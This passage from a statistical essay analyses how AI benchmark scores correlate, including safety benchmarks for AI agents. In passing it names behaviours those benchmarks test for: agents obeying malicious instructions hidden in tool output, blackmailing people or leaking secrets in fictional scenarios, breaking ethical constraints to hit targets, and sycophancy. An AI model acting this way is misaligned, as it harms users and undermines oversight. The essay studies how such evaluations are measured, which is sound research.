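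Smola's tests on later models were closer to that situation, and the results were mixed. On HELM Lite, a suite of general benchmarks, correlations from 30 old models predicted 61 newer ones with an $R^2$ of 0.72. But this $R^2$ compares the errors with those from guessing the old models' average, so predicting that the new models are better is enough to raise it. Measured against the new models' own average, $R^2$ was 0.37. On Epoch AI's data, split at January 2025, the same change of baseline lowered $R^2$ from 0.64 to −0.96, which means that guessing the new models' average would have halved the squared error. Nobody knows that average in advance, so guessing it isn't a usable method, but the comparison shows that the predictions were poor at distinguishing one new model from another.

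Predictions are also less accurate for models from unfamiliar families, though the problem is milder. When Smola held out one developer's embedding models at a time, the average $R^2$ on MTEB fell from 0.77 to 0.62, with values for individual developers ranging from 0.32 to 0.87.

### Accurate prediction without a shared property

If every pair of benchmarks correlates at $r$, then $k$ known benchmarks predict another one with

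$$R^2 = \frac{k r^2}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

If benchmarks from different categories all correlate at 0.68, Epoch AI's median, then five benchmarks, each from a different category, predict a sixth from another category with an $R^2$ of 0.62. Using five benchmarks from the sixth's own category, all correlated at 0.79, would raise this only to 0.75. As in the earlier example of honesty and harmlessness tests, most of this accuracy comes from what all the benchmarks share, so it is very little evidence of whether any two of them measure the same skill. Similarly, in Smola's MMLU table, five randomly chosen subjects predict the others almost as well as the best five.

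Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether predicting a benchmark's scores depends on having other benchmarks from the same category. For each of 43 benchmarks, they removed all the others in its category and predicted its scores again. The errors did not change detectably. The errors did increase when they removed every benchmark that correlated at 0.85 or more with the target, regardless of category.

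A predictable benchmark can still measure something that other benchmarks don't. An $R^2$ of 0.62 leaves 38% of the variance unexplained, and that part may contain everything the evaluator cares about. Smola simulated the arrival of a new kind of benchmark by hiding one group of related tests while choosing five others to run. On MTEB and the pooled leaderboards, the chosen five predicted the hidden group no better than five random tests did. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that inferring a score does not replace running the benchmark, which can also reveal where a model fails or whether it has seen the test data.

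The number of factors that predicts best is not a count of abilities either. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different ranks with a standard completion method, found the lowest error at rank 2, and concluded that two numbers largely determine a model's scores. But adding a real factor improves predictions only if we can estimate it well enough from the data. The same trade-off sets the higher cut-off in Dobriban and Owen's DDPA+. With so few scores per benchmark, a third or fourth factor could exist and still make predictions worse. A factor shared by five of the 133 benchmarks would affect less than 4% of the columns, so even a perfect estimate would barely change the median error.

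The other evidence comes from parts of the table with no gaps, where two components explain more than 90% of the variance. These parts are small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on 13. With six models there are at most five components, and the first two would explain roughly two thirds of the variance even in pure noise. The result is good evidence for a dominant factor but little evidence of how many smaller factors the 133 benchmarks share.

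The best rank also depends on the method. BenchPress gives each model an offset and two factor values, so its "rank 2" allows models to differ in three ways. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos held out the newest 17 models, rank 2 was still best for the transformed scores, but ranks 1, 2 and 3 did about equally well on the raw percentages. They say that rank 2 suits the current table and that the best rank may change as the table grows.

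## Correlations among safety benchmarks in small panels

Safety evaluators also use correlations between benchmarks, often from about 20 models, to argue that a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability, or that several safety benchmarks measure one property called safety. A panel of 20 models can support the claim about capability fairly well when the correlation is strong, but it usually can't settle whether the benchmarks share a safety property.

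### Comparing safety scores with a capability score

The best-known evidence that safety benchmarks track capability comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They tested models that are now far behind the best ones, using a simple method:

1. Run 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and standardise the scores.
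2. Extract the first principal component and use it to give each model one capability score. This component explained 70.8% of the variance.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.675, and Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.4 low. The table gives some of their results. I have added approximate 95% intervals, calculated as if the 26 models were independent.

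| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| MT-Bench (quality of answers in conversation) | 0.79 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| Discrim-Eval (discrimination in decisions) | 0.33 | −0.06 to 0.64 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 0.29 | −0.12 to 0.61 |
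| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.63 to 0.08 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.38 |
| WMDP, biosecurity (lacking hazardous knowledge) | −0.88 | −0.94 to −0.74 |

One study found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with capability. The scoring method often mattered as much as the topic. On TruthfulQA, the correlation with capability was 0.81 for multiple-choice questions but 0.33 for the truthfulness of free-form answers, where a model can score well by declining to comment.

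The contrast is even larger for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues correlated calibration on the knowledge test MMLU with accuracy on the same test, and found a correlation of 0.96 using the Brier score but 0.20 using calibration error. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the average of $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of correct answers at a given confidence level. This second term shrinks as a model approaches 100% accuracy, so a more accurate model gets a better Brier score even if its calibration is no better.

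A reader objected that these correlations describe the history of AI development more than the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation without any deeper connection. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't show causation and could change with other models or new safety techniques, but defended them as a practical first step towards working out which safety problems will persist as models improve.

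The results for base models, which have had no chat training, support this caution. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated with capability at −0.79 among 27 base models, compared with −0.31 among the chat models. On BBQ's ambiguous questions about social groups, the correlation was +0.31 for base models and −0.37 for chat models.

### Why a capability score works with 26 models

As in the 20-model panel, a few models are enough to estimate a strong general factor. With 26 models and 12 benchmarks, the earlier formula gives a squared cosine of about 0.98 between the estimated and true capability directions. The exact benchmark weights also matter little. Based on the correlations Ren and colleagues published, a plain average of the 12 standardised scores would correlate with their capability score at about 0.99.

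They also decided in advance to correlate each safety benchmark with one capability score, so the analysis doesn't search through possible groups of benchmarks.

Strong correlations have narrower intervals than weak ones. The 26 models come from only eight developers, and eight of the models are versions of Qwen-1.5, so they carry less information than 26 independent models would. But even if they carried only as much information as 13 independent models, the interval for TruthfulQA would run from 0.47 to 0.94, still above the cut-off of 0.4.

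The low correlations are less certain. The data for Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs are compatible with a true correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.62 that Ren and colleagues found for Chatbot Arena and described as high. So the study is good evidence that some safety benchmarks correlate with capability, but weaker evidence that others don't.

"Mostly measures capability" is also a stronger claim than "correlates with capability". A correlation of 0.81 corresponds to 66% shared variance, but the interval runs from 38% to 83%. The remaining variance could be noise or real differences in safety.

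### A trade-off that disappeared

To ask whether several benchmarks measure the same safety property, an evaluator has to compare safety benchmarks with each other. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for four benchmarks of AI agents:

- R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools.
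- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that a user requests.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, in a simulated workplace.

The panel included up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. Only 18 models had usable scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and five had scores on AgentDojo. For R-Judge, the comparisons below use specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels as safe.

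Across 18 models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a rank correlation of +0.02. Across the first seven, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also raise more false alarms.

The seven-model result is not strong evidence. Its 95% interval runs from −0.94 to +0.22, and about one in seven pairs of unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of at least 0.64 in either direction. Four benchmarks form six pairs, so if all four were unrelated, at least one pair would reach 0.64 more than half the time. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or more in size, which is about the rate for unrelated benchmarks.

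It would be just as wrong to treat +0.02 as proof that the benchmarks are unrelated. Fisher's transformation, which the gene-list calculation also used, gives an approximate 95% interval:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.02) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{15}}\right) = -0.45 \text{ to } +0.48.$$

The table shows the same calculation for all three pairs. The last column gives the range of correlations that Wang and colleagues found when they left out one developer at a time.

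| Pair | Models | Correlation | 95% interval | Leaving out one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 | −0.45 to 0.48 | −0.22 to 0.39 |
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | +0.30 | −0.15 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 | −0.68 to 0.15 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

Wang and colleagues do show that one benchmark can't replace another for ranking these 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score but correctly labels only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as safe, the worst result. A developer choosing among them would pick a different model depending on the benchmark, whatever the correlation in a larger population.

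### Other correlations that changed with the panel

Several other correlations in the audit changed as the researchers added models. The capability score is the average of standardised scores on MMLU and the science test GPQA. "Avoiding blackmail" means not blackmailing people or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios.

| Correlation between | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20) |
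| R-Judge and avoiding blackmail, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18) | +0.23 (25) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

The three correlations that started large shrank, while the one that started near zero grew. We'd expect this from noisy estimates, since an unusually large one is likely to be partly luck. The larger panels also contain the smaller ones, which hides some of the disagreement between them. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail was +0.07.

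The fall from 0.85 to 0.16 also shows that comparisons with capability can be unreliable in a small panel. With nine models, the confidence interval around 0.85 runs from 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes the later value. The interval assumes that the models are a random sample, but the first nine models a research team tests are not.

The scoring rule matters here too. R-Judge's official metric, F1, correlated with MMLU at 0.76 in the larger panel, compared with 0.16 for specificity. F1 combines precision and recall for the label "unsafe", so it gives no direct credit for recognising harmless behaviour. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would get

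$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} = 0.69,$$

which beats five of the 21 models with valid results.

### No factors, but little power to find one

Wang and colleagues also applied parallel analysis to the three safety benchmarks and two capability tests. With rank correlations, it retained no factors because the first component's eigenvalue was 2.04 (40.8% of the variance), below the threshold of 2.18. With ordinary correlations, the eigenvalue was 2.44 (48.7% of the variance), apparently high enough to retain the component. But that component contrasted AgentHarm with the other four measures, including both capability tests, so it would have been a poor candidate for a general safety factor.

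Parallel analysis could easily have missed a real safety factor. If the three safety benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.4 in the population and were unrelated to the capability tests, a rough calculation puts the average first sample eigenvalue at about 2.2, so parallel analysis would miss the factor about half the time.

The power of a single correlation is similarly limited. Wang and colleagues report that with 18 models, the smallest correlation they had an 80% chance of detecting was about 0.62. The formula for the interval gives the same answer. A two-sided 5% test needs an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, and an 80% chance of getting one requires the true value to be another 0.84 standard errors away:

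$$\tanh\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{15}}\right) = 0.62.$$

For comparison, the average correlation among the capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing* was 0.675. This panel could probably detect a correlation that strong, but not a much weaker one.

### Shrinkage doesn't replace missing models

This problem came from having too few models, and shrinkage would not have solved it. With eighteen models, the covariance matrix is already invertible for the three safety benchmarks, and for all five columns when the capability tests are included.

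Shrinkage towards the identity would have reduced the apparent trade-off in the seven-model panel. For two columns that correlate at −0.64, Schäfer and Strimmer's formula would give a shrinkage intensity of around one half, and so a shrunken correlation of about −0.3. This happens to be closer to the later estimate. But the formula would shrink a real trade-off of that size by the same amount, so the shrunken value wouldn't help an evaluator tell whether the trade-off was real.

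In the 18-model panel, the correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm is far smaller than its sampling noise, so if an analyst shrank that pair alone, the estimated shrinkage intensity would reach 1 and the correlation would become exactly zero. An evaluator might take this as confirmation that the two benchmarks measure separate things, even though the shrinkage target produced the zero.

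### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, made a similar comparison with 12 newer models. They used AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. For the 11 models with complete scores, they measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically. $W$ was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which they described as consistent with four independent dimensions of safety.

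$W$ is easier to interpret as an average rank correlation. For $m$ benchmarks without ties,

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1},$$

so $W = 0.10$ corresponds to an average of −0.2, and four unrelated rankings would have an average $W$ of 0.25. (Recalculating $W$ from the published scores, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which is also far from significant.) To be significant with 11 models, $W$ has to exceed about 0.46, an average correlation of 0.28. If the true average were about that high, the test would miss it roughly half the time.

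InjecAgent also barely distinguishes these models. Ten of the 11 had no failures in 50 cases, and Grok 4.20 had one. That single failure determines every correlation between InjecAgent and the other benchmarks. Its rank correlation with AgentHarm is about +0.5 only because Grok 4.20 also has the worst AgentHarm score.

The strongest relationship was negative. Models that resisted hidden instructions on AgentDojo tended to break more constraints on ODCV-Bench (Kendall correlation −0.53, p = 0.016). Li and colleagues don't count this as significant because, with six pairs to test, they required a p-value below 0.008.

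The larger study by Desai and colleagues also found weak agreement among its 39 safety benchmarks, which cover seven concepts, often even between benchmarks of the same concept. With 53 independent models, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.38. The study's models come from 31 families and so aren't fully independent, which probably makes the correlation detectable at that rate somewhat higher. The study is still better evidence of weak correlations than either agent study.

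### Why weak correlations don't establish separate properties

Two benchmarks can depend on the same property of a model and still have a correlation of zero, even when it is measured precisely, because opposing influences can cancel. Ability and training style may cancel in this way for MATH and MuSR. With safety benchmarks, general caution might raise both scores while capability raises one and lowers the other.

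AgentHarm scores may partly reflect capability. The benchmark measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model that tries to do harm and fails looks safe. Llama-3.1-8B may owe part of its top score to incompetence. R-Judge, by contrast, tests judgement, which a more capable model should be better at.

Tied scores can also weaken a correlation. When Wang and colleagues tested resistance to jailbreaks with a single prompt template, 11 of 22 models refused every request and so tied for the top score. Averaging over three templates removed these ties and raised the capability-adjusted correlation with AgentHarm from 0.50 to 0.72.

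Noise from too few test items is a less likely explanation in this audit. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items in half and compared the models' scores on the two halves. The estimated reliability was at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so this noise would lower their correlations by only about 4%.

A strong negative correlation can be evidence of a shared property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with 134 models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. All three seem to reflect how readily a model refuses, which raises scores on the first two and lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard.

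### Stating the claim as an equivalence test

An ordinary significance test can't support the claim that two benchmarks are unrelated, because a small panel makes a non-significant result likely whatever the truth is. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest correlation that would matter in practice, and then tests two hypotheses:

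$$\rho \le -\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho \ge \delta.$$

If the evaluator can reject both the hypothesis that the correlation is $-\delta$ or lower and the hypothesis that it is $\delta$ or higher, each at the 5% level, they can conclude that it lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the correlation fits inside that range.

The 90% interval for the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm runs from −0.38 to +0.42. A margin of 0.3 therefore doesn't support the claim that they are nearly unrelated; the margin would have to be above 0.42. Ren and colleagues put the limit for a low correlation at 0.4, so few people would call two benchmarks separate because their correlation is probably below 0.42.

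The table gives the number of independent models needed for an 80% chance of success. The last column assumes that the true correlation is exactly zero, which is the most favourable case. Rank correlations require a few per cent more models.

| Correlation | Models needed to detect it | Models needed to show that the true value is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 93 |
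| 0.2 | 194 | 212 |

The panel used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is large enough to make a claim of near-zero correlation plausible. They found three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and the correlation between the first two was 0.01. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation from 134 independent models, its 90% interval is −0.13 to +0.15, which fits within a margin of ±0.2. If the models were equivalent to only 30 independent ones, the interval would not fit even within ±0.3.

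But the three factors also match the scoring methods. The four benchmarks on the refusal factor all use language models as judges. The two on the contextual harm factor are the only ones scored by searching for set phrases, and the two on the truthfulness factor use other kinds of automatic scorer. The factors might therefore partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers. The number of factors is also uncertain, because one version of parallel analysis retained three and another retained two.

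### The strongest association in the audit

Claiming that two benchmarks measure the same property requires an interval that excludes weak correlations. Wang and colleagues came closest with AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that they combined with the three jailbreak templates. After adjusting for capability, they found a correlation of +0.72 between the two benchmarks across 19 models. When they randomly shuffled the adjusted scores, a correlation this strong appeared about once in 2,000 tries.

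The size of the correlation is much less certain. If the 19 models were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.39 to 0.89. But they come from only eight developers, and when Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers, the interval widened to 0.17–0.97, which includes both weak and near-perfect correlations.

The correlation also depends on two models that had StrongREJECT scores but no valid AgentHarm results. Wang and colleagues tried every combination of possible AgentHarm scores for them, and the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But in the least favourable case, the interval based on developers ran from −0.22 to +0.90.

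Wang and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, as the tests' designs would suggest. OpenAI models graded both tests, so shared grading errors could contribute to the agreement. Using Gemini instead to measure refusals on AgentHarm gave a similar correlation of 0.67, which makes that explanation less likely. The correlation did not clearly extend to other kinds of safety. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail was only +0.13, with an interval of −0.39 to +0.59.

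## Study designs that add the missing information

To narrow the audit's interval for AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, an evaluator needs information that the score table lacks. A different estimator would not have narrowed the interval, because it would have used the same 19 models from the same eight developers. The missing information can come from more independent models, from knowledge of what each benchmark tests, or from an experiment that modifies a model and records which scores change.

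### How many independent models

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that one pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.79 and another pair at only 0.68, Epoch AI's medians within and across categories. If two separate sets of $n$ models supply the two correlations, the difference between them has a variance of about $2/(n-3)$ on Fisher's scale. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference must again be 2.8 standard errors, so

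$$n = 3 + 2\left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.79) - \operatorname{artanh}(0.68)}\right)^2 \approx 270$$

in each set. Samples of this size can still leave a visible difference unresolved. In a fictional example from *cocor*, a paper on software for comparing correlations, values of 0.32 among 291 people and 0.20 among 334 do not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

In an ordinary score table, the same models supply both correlations, so some of the errors cancel. By the standard formulas for this case, the requirement drops to about 150 models if the two pairs share a benchmark and 190 if they don't. The other benchmarks help even more, because the evaluator can use them to estimate and remove the general factor. The evaluator then needs to test whether a remaining correlation of 0.34 differs from zero, which takes about 65 models.

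Finding a group that nobody has named in advance is harder. Take four benchmarks that correlate at 0.79, in a panel of 100 where all other pairs correlate at 0.68. Without the general factor, each benchmark has a variance of 0.32, and the four share a covariance of 0.11. Their leading eigenvalue is $0.32 + 3 \times 0.11 = 0.65$, or $L = 2.03$ relative to the noise. Passing the detection threshold requires

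$$n > \frac{100}{(2.03-1)^2} \approx 95.$$

The fuller calculation used earlier, in which the general factor absorbs a little of what the four share, gives 102.

| Question | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| Does a pair at 0.79 differ from a pair at 0.68, using separate sets of models? | 270 per set |
| Does it differ, using the same models for both? | 150–190 |
| Does a named pair correlate beyond the general factor? | 65 |
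| Does a named group of four correlate beyond the general factor? | fewer than 20 |
| Do the eigenvalues reveal an unnamed group of four among 100 benchmarks? | 95–100 |
| Does the eigenvector have a squared cosine of one half with that group's direction? | about 300 |

These figures are rough and assume normally distributed scores. More models are needed when some of them are related. With families of five models and a within-family correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size formula multiplies each figure by about 3.6, so 95 becomes roughly 340. Adding old models to reach that number may also change the correlations being estimated, as pooling across tissues did in gene networks.

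The fourth and fifth rows of the table concern the same four benchmarks. An evaluator who can name the group before seeing any scores needs about 80 fewer models.

### Outside knowledge about the benchmarks

The simplest way to use such knowledge is to build it into the shrinkage target. An evaluator could rate how similar each pair of benchmarks is in content, fit a straight line that predicts the correlations from the ratings, and shrink towards the line's predictions. The line has only two parameters, so estimating it takes far less data than estimating 4,950 separate correlations.

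The ratings must not come from the scores. *CrossEnv* (2026), which describes a method for training agents across several software environments, measures task similarity by comparing the meaning of the instructions. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning steps instead. One language model solved 1,470 tasks, and another labeled each step as planning, executing, checking and so on. On a scale where 0 means the same mix of steps, mathematics and coding differed by 0.18, mathematics and knowledge-based tasks (such as law and medicine) by 0.29, and coding and knowledge-based tasks by 0.69.

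Experts could also rate how much each benchmark depends on each of, say, five skills, and the evaluator could use the ratings as fixed loadings in a factor model. For 100 benchmarks, the evaluator would then estimate 115 parameters, made up of 100 specific variances and the 15 variances and covariances of the skills. This also removes the rotation problem, because the ratings define the factors.

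A panel still has to cover the skills of interest. *Certifiable Evaluation* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues) proves that if $r$ capabilities determine all scores, a benchmark with fewer than $r$ tasks can't give useful guarantees about unseen tasks. It estimates $r$ at 8 in a table of 157 models and 86 tasks. But the framework assumes that the unseen tasks draw on the same capabilities, and the evaluator of a new safety test often wants to find out whether they do.

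A mostly correct target can mislead more than a completely wrong one. If someone sorted the 100 benchmarks into categories at random, the average correlations within and across categories would be nearly equal, and the categories would have almost no effect on the target. Now suppose the categories are right except for one benchmark, which an evaluator has filed under honesty although it correlates with the honesty tests at only 0.68. The target for those pairs is about 0.79. With a shrinkage intensity of 0.9, plausible for 20 models, the average estimate is

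$$0.9 \times 0.79 + 0.1 \times 0.68 = 0.78.$$

The benchmark now appears to belong with the honesty tests, and nearly all of the apparent evidence comes from its label.

Held-out developers provide a test of whether the outside knowledge helped:

1. Set aside every model from one developer.
2. Use the remaining models to estimate the correlations, the target and the shrinkage intensity.
3. Hide each benchmark's scores in turn for the held-out models, and predict them from the other benchmarks.
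4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the constant-correlation target, and again with the informed target after shuffling the benchmarks' names.
5. Do the same for every other developer.

If the informed target beats constant correlation, it has improved the predictions. If it also beats the shuffled version, the gain depends on which benchmarks are grouped together, not just on the target being more flexible. Small groups barely affect the total error, so the evaluator should report the error separately for the benchmarks in the group being studied.

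This test needs a reasonable number of developers. With eight developers, a target that wins for all of them has a two-sided p-value of 0.008, but one that wins for only seven has a p-value of 0.07. These p-values are too low because the eight training sets overlap.

The comparison should also change only one thing at a time. Kearns reports that the structured capabilities model, which includes model size as outside information, predicts held-out benchmarks better than observational scaling laws. However, the two methods also differ in how they extract the capabilities, and Kearns's factors were almost the same without model size. Including model size may therefore explain little of the improvement.

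Testing on held-out developers can't catch every mistake. If the content ratings mostly reflect a shared answer format, the target may predict well for every developer and still be mislabeled.

### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the dominant factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want many abilities and developers fund work on all of them.

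Scores alone can't separate these explanations because both are consistent with the same one-factor model, $x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + u_{ij}$. The factor $f_i$ is an ability of the AI model in the deep world, and the developer's overall effort, spread over separate skills, in the contingent world. The covariance matrix is the same either way, so even scores from unlimited AI models wouldn't distinguish them.

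Training a model on one skill can help distinguish the two worlds. The model's score on every other benchmark should rise in proportion to that benchmark's loading if the training raises a single underlying ability, and stay the same if the abilities are separate. Low transfer isn't decisive, though, because even in the deep world, training might improve only $u_{ij}$, the part of a score specific to the trained benchmark.

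Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran an experiment close to this ideal. They trained a separate copy of one model on each of five environments, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They then tested every copy on all five. The environments cover online shopping (WebShop), questions that require a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). The table gives the changes in score, in points, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

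| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The average gain is 41.5 points in the trained environment and 3.4 elsewhere. A single ability can't easily explain the pattern, because if every environment reflected it, training in one environment would move all the scores in the same direction. Training on BabyAI raised the TextCraft score but sharply lowered the WebShop score. Transfer also depends on which environment is tested. On average, training in other environments raised the BabyAI score by 10.6 points, about half as much as training on BabyAI itself, but did not raise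 the SearchQA score.

Some of these changes may not involve abilities. BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues found that the trained agent depended on the list. The loss on WebShop could therefore come mostly from its different interface. The models are also small by current standards.

A larger model showed more transfer. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office-type tasks, first using another model's successful attempts and then using reinforcement learning. None of the tasks involved software engineering. The model's success rate on held-out tasks of the same kind rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. It also rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line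 work.

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks is about 2.6 standard errors, so the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain it. But Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once, and they work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data. The model ran a formal test in 73.3% of software runs, up from 37.5%, which suggests that a general habit of checking its work carried over. Their reward also encouraged the model to use tools and finish its attempts, so part of the transfer may be greater persistence.

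*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports the strongest transfer of these experiments. Training a model to predict how a computer terminal responds raised its score in that domain by 14.2 points and its scores in three untrained domains by 5.0 to 11.8 points. All four tests measure how well the model predicts an environment's response, so they have much more in common than typical benchmarks do.

Transfer also depends on how the model is trained. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics questions, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating a stronger model's worked answers.

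| Benchmark | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests (average) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both methods nearly doubled the mathematics score, but only imitation worsened performance on programming and instruction-following. An evaluator who used only imitation might have concluded that mathematics and instruction-following trade off against each other.

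Training on one domain can improve performance on another without the reverse being true, and a correlation can't show this because it is symmetric. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that a small model gained about 20 points in mathematics whichever of four domains it was trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores each improved mainly with training in that same domain. The model had no chat training beforehand, so some of the gain in mathematics may come from learning how to present an answer.

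Hu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, coding and knowledge-based questions. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points. It also raised coding scores but lowered knowledge scores, and the average of the two fell by 1.8 points. Training on knowledge-based questions improved mathematics but made the model worse at knowledge-based tasks, so this run doesn't show what happens when knowledge-based reasoning improves.

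Effects this small are hard to separate from differences between runs or in grading. After one pass through the mathematics data, the main model trained on it scored 87.1% on the MATH-500 test, while a checkpoint from a longer run scored 72.6%.

In these experiments, some training carried over to other tasks, especially those with similar demands, but usually much less than we would expect if the tasks all relied on a single ability. The results therefore fit neither of Epoch AI's worlds exactly. None of the experiments tested whether safety benchmarks share a property.

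An evaluator could train several base models to do better on one of the five deception benchmarks and measure the changes on the other four. A control copy of each model should receive the same amount of training on something unrelated. Comparing each model with its own control removes most differences in general ability, which dominate ordinary correlations.

The number of base models needed depends on how many questions each benchmark has. With 100 questions per benchmark and 60% accuracy, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6.9 points. Detecting an average transfer of 5 points with 80% power then takes 15 to 20 base models. With 1,000 questions the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and variation between training runs may matter more, so the evaluator should repeat some of the runs.

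### What to report

An evaluator who draws conclusions from correlations should give readers five pieces of information.

- **The number of model families, as well as the number of models.** The report should say what makes two models related, such as a shared base model or developer.
- **The counting rule.** This covers both which models count as distinct and how the analyst chose the number of factors. If the 156 "distinct" models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* came in families of five with a correlation of 0.8, they would carry as much information as 44 independent models. Epoch AI merged different reasoning settings of the same model and kept the highest score, which is a clear rule that others can apply.
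- **The shrinkage target and intensity.** The report should include the result for at least one other target, and say whether the analyst chose the benchmark groups before seeing the scores.
- **An interval from resampling whole families.** The analyst draws families at random with replacement, keeps all the models in each, and repeats the entire analysis, including the choice of intensity. The middle 95% of a thousand or more results gives the interval. It is unreliable with fewer than about ten families, and it suits correlations better than eigenvalues, which repeated families tend to inflate.
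- **The result on held-out families.** For a prediction, this is the error compared with that of a simple baseline, such as the general factor alone. For a claimed group of benchmarks, it is whether the group still correlates beyond the general factor in families that played no part in choosing it.
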